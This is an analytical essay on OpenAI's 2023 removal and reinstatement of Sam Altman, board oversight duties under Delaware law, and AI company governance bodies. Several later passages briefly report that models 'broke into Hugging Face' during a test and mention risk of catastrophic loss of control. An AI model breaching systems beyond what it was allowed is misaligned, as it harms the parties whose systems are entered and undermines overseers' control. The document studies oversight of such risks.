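The board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including its for-profit business. In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, and no investor had a vote.

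Nobody seriously disputed that the board could dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year, which reduced a majority from five votes to four. Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record).

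Both sides had reason to care who filled the empty board seats. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony about attempts to add an AI safety expert. The candidates included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet, and said he generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups.

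In April 2023 Altman had also suggested that D'Angelo should leave the board. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, a service that offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had agreed to exclude anyone closely involved with a company that trained competing models. Poe did not train any, so Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. She may be right, but a director who is also a customer and sells competitors' products has a conflict of interest, even if the board's rule did not cover it.

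Another of Toner's examples is harder to defend. She testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after the three independent directors objected.

### How the concerns reached the directors

Murati first complained to Altman himself. In a September 2022 document, which Field (2026) describes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, she wrote that "constant panic around our projects" was causing chaos. She also asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than to other people. A year later, her complaints reached the board through her conversations with directors and screenshots she gave Sutskever.

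Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever approached her with his own concerns about Altman. After he spoke to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he felt if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

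The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In one example, Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another section alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

This was whistleblowing in the ordinary sense, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code probably did not protect most of it. The section covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and telling two colleagues different things is not usually illegal.

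The memo relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from her. The memo also claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to the colleague who, according to the memo, had sat in on Murati's meetings with Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

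That is a fair criticism of the memo but a weaker criticism of the board, because the directors had also heard from Murati directly. They could still have asked an outside lawyer to interview the half-dozen people the memo named. Those interviews might have taken a week or two, and each would have increased the chance that Altman found out.

Sutskever also had too many roles. He supplied much of the evidence, favoured dismissal and then cast a vote that the other three needed for a majority of the six-member board. The case would have been more convincing if someone outside the quarrel had checked it first.

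### From dismissal to reinstatement

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, the day before the announcement. The document named Murati interim chief executive, and the four told her that evening. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) gives the vote as 4–0. Altman found out on a video call at about noon on Friday.

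OpenAI (2023) announced the removal almost immediately, saying that after "a deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The statement gave no example of either lying or withholding information. Sutskever later described the process as "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

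The directors wanted Brockman to give up his board seat but stay at the company. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) says three others reportedly left that day, including Pachocki, who has since succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. In its first statement, quoted by O'Brien (2023), Microsoft said it remained "committed to Mira and their team".

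On Saturday, Lightcap told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Managers had now given employees a fuller explanation than the directors had, one that made the dismissal sound like a misunderstanding.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors discussed making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI as well. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026).

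By Sunday the directors were negotiating over Altman's return while looking for someone to replace Murati, who wanted him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked how things were going, she answered, "Directionally very bad." He offered to walk away if that would help. The board issued a second statement defending its decision and blaming Altman's "lack of transparency", but still gave no examples. Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on something, apparently this statement.

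The directors then appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Around midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff published a letter to the board threatening to join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees. The first published versions of the letter had about 500 signatures, and Field puts the eventual number at more than 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

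The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman made concessions. D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman accepted an outside law firm's review of the events.

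McCauley doubted that Taylor would be impartial. She testified that Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and that, as far as she could recall, Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever knew of no reason to question the independence of either Taylor or Summers. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

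### The reasons the former directors gave

Toner and McCauley said little in public about their reasons until May 2024, when they argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits. They wrote that senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Two days later, Toner gave details in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show.

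They gave more detail when lawyers questioned them under oath in 2025. Musk's lawyers asked McCauley about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision.

| What McCauley says Altman did | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | Toner agrees. Altman did propose other candidates |
| Said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one |
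| Did not tell directors that a test of GPT-4 in India had skipped joint safety review | The Journal reported that Microsoft ran the test, and that a director heard about it from an employee in a hallway |
| Did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner and Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, both say so |
| Told others that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board | McCauley says she never said it |
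| Said the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip safety review | Murati testified that this was untrue |

The "safety board" here is the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed models before release and had no power over OpenAI's directors.

The claim about ChatGPT is well supported. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, who has children with Musk but sent Altman a message of support on the day of his dismissal, recalled that the whole board had been extremely concerned. An innocent explanation for the silence is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, based on a type of model it had already released, and few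 people there expected it to become famous. That makes the omission easier to forgive, but the directors still lacked information they needed.

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. The directors learned that Altman owned it after guests at a dinner asked D'Angelo how it worked and he emailed colleagues to find out. Toner complained that Altman had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied in 2024 that it had put the fund in his name because that was quickest, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Toner testified that he did. The fund's documents could settle that point. Even if OpenAI is right, Altman should have told the directors about the arrangement himself.

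The best evidence on **safety processes** concerns GPT-4 Turbo, because Altman spoke to Murati directly. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that he falsely told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. She says she made sure it went through the board. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, which conflicts with her account. The evidence that Altman made a false statement about a safety check is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a check was skipped.

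The dispute over an academic paper Toner had co-written began in October 2023. The paper compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman complained that such criticism from a director was damaging while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. Sutskever agreed, calling the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

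Toner says the problem was that Altman then misled other directors to push her out. If McCauley is right that he made up the opinion he attributed to her, he pursued a reasonable complaint dishonestly. McCauley is a good witness on this point because she knows what she said, though she may not know exactly how Altman repeated it.

### How Altman and the company replied

When Toner's interview came out, Altman said he disagreed very significantly with her recollection of events. Taylor and Summers wrote to The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' claims and had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Taylor also cited the law firm's review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason the old board acted. Atkins (2026) reports in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* that the judge excluded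 the review from the trial, so the jury could not consider that conclusion.

In court, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News. He defended himself as a "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. That is a fair complaint about the process, since the directors had not presented the memo to him before they voted.

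These replies address the general charge better than the specific ones. Taylor and Summers could report how Altman treated them in 2024, when he knew people were watching him closely, but not what he had told a different board in 2022. A misunderstanding could explain one or two of the six incidents but is less likely to explain all of them, especially since Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley each described being misled about different things.

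### Safety, candour or a personal quarrel

Accounts from people involved give little support to the common assumption in November 2023 that the directors had seen something frightening in OpenAI's research. Reuters reported that month that staff had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*, but McCauley's six incidents do not include Q*. Shear, who asked about the reasons for the removal before he took the job, wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

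Safety still mattered to the decision. Three of the six incidents concern safety reviews and a fourth concerns a safety expert. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. They did not need to believe that any particular model was dangerous, because a board cannot find out whether one is if the person who reports to it on safety is unreliable.

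Lack of candour is therefore the best explanation for Altman's removal. The directors gave this reason on the day and have not changed it since. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. The explanation also fits the testimony of Murati, who had campaigned for Altman's return and so had no reason to help the directors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

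Personal conflict explains some of the timing. Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo and Toner, so both had reason to fear losing their seats if they waited. Sutskever's complaint about Pachocki partly concerned his own position in the company. But the four directors were not a faction with a common grudge. Sutskever had recently favoured Toner's departure, and he testified that he had not met her or McCauley often in 2023.

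OpenAI's lawyer also questioned Sutskever about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic, which might suggest that she acted for a competitor. The merger talks with Anthropic are poor evidence for this because they took place after the dismissal, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. The talks were still a serious misjudgement, because directors who wanted staff to trust them should not have considered handing the company to its closest competitor within a day or two of removing Altman.

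The removal failed because the board carried it out poorly, but that does not show that the board's reasons were bad. Murati, for example, stood by her criticisms of Altman but also testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

### What a former director may disclose

Directors owe the corporation a duty of loyalty, which includes keeping its confidential information secret. This duty generally still covers what they learned in office after they leave, and they may also have signed a confidentiality agreement. A former director can give opinions and discuss facts that are already public, including anything the company or a court has published. Toner's remark that she learned of ChatGPT from Twitter did not reveal a business secret. Publishing the directors' emails about the Startup Fund would have been much riskier.

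Legal advice has stronger protection. The right to keep it private belongs to the corporation, and in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985) the US Supreme Court held that control of this right passes to new management. Once Taylor's board took over, Toner and McCauley needed its consent to reveal what the old board's lawyers had told it in November 2023, even to defend themselves.

A former director can speak more freely to officials. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, and a director who suspects misuse of a charity's assets can report it to them. The federal trade secret immunity and the ban on impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission protect former directors as well as employees. A subpoena also overrides most promises of secrecy, which is why the 2025 testimony is so much more detailed than the 2024 interview. Legal advice remains protected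 even under subpoena.

Unlike the EU's Whistleblower Directive, American whistleblower laws otherwise give independent directors little protection. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees, and independent directors usually are not employees. The most likely retaliation against a director is a lawsuit for defamation or breach of confidence, not dismissal.

The four directors had far more freedom to explain themselves while they still made up the whole board. A majority of a company's board can normally decide to release its confidential information, so from 17 to 21 November they could have authorised a statement describing two or three incidents. California law also gives people some protection from defamation claims when they share information in good faith with others who have a legitimate interest in it. This would probably have covered a private briefing for staff.

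The board had reasons to be cautious about giving specifics. A specific accusation of lying invites a lawsuit, and Altman's texts to Murati show that he too was worried about "crazy lawsuits" from the board. Examples such as GPT-4 Turbo would also have identified Murati as a source. But once she was interim chief executive, the board could have asked for her permission, and if she refused, it would have learned before the announcement that she would not support it.

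### Why the board lost

The directors never lost their legal power. Nobody could force them to resign, and Altman needed their agreement to return. But they did not control the staff, computers and technology that made OpenAI valuable.

The staff had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Heath describes a text in which Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity if they moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. The $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though early employees would have held much more than recent ones.

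Employees also had reasons other than money to sign the letter. Many admired Altman, and McCauley heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Signing was also safer than refusing once several hundred colleagues had signed. The company might collapse and everyone's shares become worthless if Altman stayed away, and a missing signature might look disloyal if he returned. The 750 people who signed had not heard the board's reasons for removing him, so the letter is not evidence that they had weighed those reasons.

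The employees' threat to leave may have been weaker than it looked. Under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, people who left risked losing their vested equity. Microsoft said it would match their pay, but it is unclear whether it would also have bought out their shares, which might have cost about twice the $13 billion it had already invested in OpenAI. The directors could have waited to find out. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

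Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. Researchers who quit normally leave their models behind, but Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran it, so a group there could have continued much of the same work. OpenAI could not easily have replaced its staff or its supplier. Although Microsoft had no seat on the board, Altman's texts show him and Nadella together rejecting D'Angelo's proposal for a new set of directors. The board gave Nadella almost no chance to stay neutral, though telling him its reasons a day earlier might not have won his support.

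The board's silence did the most avoidable damage. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which helps explain why the directors had no fuller statement ready. When executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. She had a point under nonprofit law, because the directors' duty was to the mission, not to the survival of the business. But the board had given staff no reason for the dismissal, and they were hearing that a director could accept the loss of their jobs.

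Murati was the wrong successor unless she was willing to defend Altman's removal. She had supplied much of the evidence, but Toner testified that she "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team so. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way things would go, and wanted the board to make the decision legitimate without understanding that her own support would do that. Murati had known about her appointment for less than a day when it became public, and nobody had secured her commitment to it. Shear was even less prepared, because he came from outside the company and had to ask for the evidence after he arrived.

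The directors could have placed Altman on paid leave while an outside lawyer checked the memo. Staff and investors would probably have accepted a temporary absence more easily than a sudden dismissal, and the board would have had time to interview witnesses and find a successor. But Altman would have known about the accusations and could have spent those weeks rallying his supporters, a risk that had worried Sutskever. When the board did dismiss him, he rallied them over a single weekend.

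## How boards investigate and answer concerns

Delaware law, which governs the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, gives directors wide discretion over how they respond to a warning but much less freedom to ignore one. It would have allowed the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 either to act as they did or to investigate first.

### What directors owe

The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they:

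1. utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls; or
2. set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

To hold directors liable, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who try but do it badly are usually not liable, so shareholders rarely win these cases.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no committee on food safety and no rule requiring managers to report them. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made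 only ice cream.

A court could easily say the same about dangerous-capability tests at a company that makes only AI models. But OpenAI has a safety committee, so a shareholder would probably have to use the second test and show that directors consciously ignored a red flag, meaning information that should make directors realize the company is probably breaking the law or heading for serious harm. In a 2021 ruling on Boeing, a Delaware judge treated the first crash of a 737 MAX as a red flag. The shareholders alleged that the board had accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

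The engineer's logs of the shortened biological weapons test, with the manager's message about the launch date, are a strong red flag, while a general complaint that the company neglects safety is a weak one. If that evidence never gets past a vice-president, its absence from the directors' papers suggests that the reporting system is poor, though the directors have not ignored the evidence. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must report red flags within their area to their superiors or the board. It is not publicly known whether the OpenAI executives who received two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach told any director.

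Directors' duty of oversight is weakest when nobody has broken a law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the court refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, and an AI company could describe a lawful but dangerous release as the same kind of misjudgment. California's SB 53 helps because it can make skipping a test a legal violation, and the quarterly reports it requires for directors create a dated record of what employees told them.

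Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh profit, the company's public benefit purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but courts accept almost any balance if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce this duty, but shareholders can if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, its listing cut the threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. Some of its employees probably hold enough to sue, though they would struggle to win.

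OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only the mission in safety decisions, so they could not defend a rushed release by citing the revenue it brought in.

### What a sound response involves

Suppose the engineer's report on the shortened test reaches a board committee ten days before the launch. A sound response would have seven steps:

1. A director reads the engineer's own words, not a manager's summary, and acknowledges them that day.
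2. The committee orders the company to keep the logs, messages and draft release notes, and to turn off automatic deletion, before the managers concerned learn the details.
3. Those managers, and any director who pressed for the launch date, take no part in the inquiry.
4. The committee tells human resources in writing that nobody may discipline the engineer without its approval while the inquiry lasts.
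5. The committee hires an investigator who has not worked for those managers and who reports to the committee alone.
6. The committee decides what to do about the launch, and later what to do about the people responsible.
7. The committee tells the engineer the outcome and publishes as much as it safely can.

The two decisions in the sixth step need different amounts of evidence. Working out who misled whom could take months, but the committee can see from the logs within an hour that nineteen days of testing are missing. If the testers resume at once, they will finish nine days after the planned launch. Finishing the tests is worth a nine-day delay, and the committee can order that delay without blaming anybody.

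The choice of investigator depends on the allegation. A law firm can find out who ordered the test to stop, but the committee needs an independent evaluator to judge whether the missing days of testing mattered. The firm's lawyers represent the company, which can later decide to reveal what the engineer told them.

The committee needs its own lawyer for the same reason. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Helen Toner complained that a company lawyer tried to pressure her during the crisis over Altman, which she called an intimidation tactic. The lawyer had reportedly warned that the directors could breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. The lawyer may have sincerely believed this, but directors in a dispute with management should not have to rely on management's lawyer for advice on their duties.

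### The WilmerHale review

An outside law firm later criticised the old OpenAI board for skipping several of these steps in 2023. The firm's review was part of the deal for Altman's return, and Semafor reported that the new board would commission it.

A special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to the summary that OpenAI published three months later, the firm's mandate was to review the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. They found that:

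- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to the dismissal;
- the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons;
- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners;
- the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond; and
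- they had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI has published no finding on whether Altman was consistently candid with the directors, which is what most people wanted to know. The directors had said he was not, and WilmerHale confirmed that this was their real reason for dismissing him. The last finding above does not clear him either, because a chief executive can repeatedly mislead a board without any rule requiring the board to dismiss him.

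In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, and that after years of this the directors could no longer believe him. An investigator can test that claim only by checking each incident and then looking at them together. WilmerHale may have done so, but the summary does not include enough detail for readers to tell.

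The review gathered evidence well. The firm heard from both sides, had three months, and examined problems that the old board had not raised. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, rightly did not sit on the special committee. But Altman ran OpenAI throughout, so employees who gave evidence about him were still working for him.

A bigger weakness was that OpenAI reinstated Altman before it hired the firm, and Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought him back. A damning report would have forced them to undo that deal and risk another staff revolt, so they had a stake in the result even if they judged the evidence fairly. In March 2024 they recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him, and he regained his board seat when the summary came out.

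OpenAI released only the summary, Fortune (2024) reported. Toner and Tasha McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In The Economist that May, they complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify keeping Altman and had not shown the investigation's report to staff, the press or the public. The new board's reply, which Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) describes, relied on the same unpublished investigation.

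The review may well be right that worries about the technology's risks or pace did not cause the dismissal, since an unnamed person familiar with the negotiations had told Semafor the same in November 2023. But the exchange was unfair because the new board had access to evidence that its critics lacked. Few people at OpenAI can now revisit the matter. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Fortune (2025), and Taylor is the only member of the special committee still on the board.

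### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after disbanding the team that studied how to control superhuman AI. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead the replacement effort. The committee consisted of four directors (Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman) and five of the company's technical leaders, so six of its nine members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI. It had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and advise the full board.

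OpenAI's safety committee could not credibly have handled a complaint about Sam Altman's safety decisions while he was a member. He left in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, describes the new version as an "independent Board oversight committee" with authority to delay a launch. It was independent of management, but all four of its members also sat on the main board.

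Until then, OpenAI's board could have weakened or abolished the committee whenever it liked. Outside pressure made that harder. In April 2025 former employees asked the Attorneys General of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from freeing its business from the nonprofit's control. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the board had been "very clear" that any change would strengthen the nonprofit, and that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The group replied that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed the request worked there. Even if some had, pointing to their employer would have been a poor answer to an argument about who should control OpenAI.

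The board announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, after talks with both Attorneys General. When they let the restructuring go ahead that October, they attached conditions that protect the committee as well as its power to halt releases. Delaware's conditions included that:

- the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company it oversees;
- its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get;
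- within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board; and
- the Attorney General gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

Kolter was the first of those two directors. The second, Paul Christiano, joined about seven weeks before the deadline, so OpenAI has met only the minimum. It was slow to appoint him, but he was a good choice. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and the OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He still advises the federal Center for AI Standards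 and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government loses his help in judging the models he knows best.

Christiano thinks outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the best evidence in the committee's favor is Kolter's testimony about its formal requests for delay. Not For Private Gain also quotes him as saying that the committee asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions. This is real oversight, but the public learned about it only because Elon Musk sued. In September, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

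Those incidents also showed a limit of the committee's best-known power, which is to halt a release. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so halting their release would have come too late. But the committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have demanded better monitoring if somebody had shown it the two employees' emails.

### The answer to the dismissed researchers

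The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 addressed their letter to the committee and two other internal bodies because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Korbak and colleagues also asked these bodies to share the letter widely inside the company.

The public answers came from management. Huo reports that on 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter, an unnamed research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Two days later, OpenAI publicly repeated that it agreed with the recommendations and defended the dismissals. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company cited an internal investigation that had found "a significant breach".

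No reply from the committee or the board appears to have become public by early December, though they may have replied privately. Directors do not normally review individual dismissals at a company of OpenAI's size, but this case deserved an exception because Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, whose investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave directors one of their few outside accounts of it. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, the committee needed to know whether it would make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators.

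The response fell short of the seven steps mainly on independence. OpenAI investigated the researchers, dismissed them, and then answered a complaint about its own investigation. The committee could have asked an outside lawyer to read the file and speak to all three. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, while Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. The lawyer could also have resolved this contradiction. Notes of the meeting, if anyone took them, might settle the point without revealing a secret.

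Finding neutral directors would have taken some care. According to the letter, Mikita Balesni was coordinating with board members on an agreement between companies, which would make those directors witnesses. METR began as a project at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. That link need not disqualify him from judging a dispute about METR, but he should disclose it first.

OpenAI has acted on one of the recommendations it accepted by going ahead with embedded evaluators. It does not appear to have published the clear rules the researchers wanted on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

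### Boards at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

The other companies' boards can investigate anything they choose. The companies differ in who could stop the board and in whether a separate body has its own power.

| Body | Can it stop a release? | Can it dismiss the chief executive? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No | No known staff of its own |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | Yes | The chief executive and president are both directors |
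| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Only by changing the board | Depends on the directors it chooses |
| Alphabet's board | Yes | Yes | Google's founders hold most of the votes that elect it |
| Meta's board | Yes | Yes, on paper | The chief executive can replace the directors |

Anthropic's Trust can change who makes a decision but cannot make the decision itself. OpenAI's committee can block a model, which is far more useful when a launch is ten days away, but it cannot remove the executive who wanted to release it. The Trust's power matters more when directors no longer believe the chief executive, as at OpenAI in 2023.

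Anthropic's safety policies of 2024 and 2025 required executives who decided to deploy a more dangerous model to send the decision and the evidence behind it to the board and the Trust before going ahead. The policies did not give the trustees a veto. The company's published reporting policy does not offer employees a channel to the trustees, so an employee with a concern would have to write to them uninvited.

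At Alphabet and Meta, decisions fall to the parent company's board, which must divide its time between AI safety and matters such as advertising, privacy and antitrust. Having many businesses may also weaken the board's legal duty to oversee AI safety. The court in *Marchand* stressed that Blue Bell had a single product, and a judge might hesitate to call one laboratory's tests mission critical for all of Alphabet. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, which might have given the laboratory its own board, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the request.

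Shareholders have sued directors of both Alphabet and Meta. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for it, settling claims that directors had exposed the company to antitrust liability. Meta's current and former directors went on trial in Delaware that July over claims that they had let the company break a privacy order, and settled on the second day. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, which protects him from dismissal, but shareholders can still sue him for failing in his duty of oversight.

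### Why inquiries fail to convince people

Boards depend on the people they supervise for most of what they know. Blue Bell's managers did not pass the listeria results to the board, and OpenAI's old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Part-time directors cannot read every test log, so a committee needs a few technical staff whom management cannot dismiss, and a budget to hire more. Embedded evaluators could help if they briefed the committee without executives in the room. The committee could then compare the evaluators' account of a test with management's.

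An investigator's ties to the company can undermine even a thorough inquiry. In 2014 General Motors released a report of more than 300 pages on why it had taken over a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The investigator, Anton Valukas, had interviewed more than 230 people. But he chaired a law firm that had long worked for General Motors, and critics pointed this out when his report cleared the chief executive and other top executives. Even an honest investigator has a reason to read ambiguous evidence favorably if their firm hopes for more work from the company.

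Critics could read and dispute Valukas's findings, but OpenAI published only a summary, so critics could argue only about whether to trust Taylor and Summers.

### The case for keeping findings confidential

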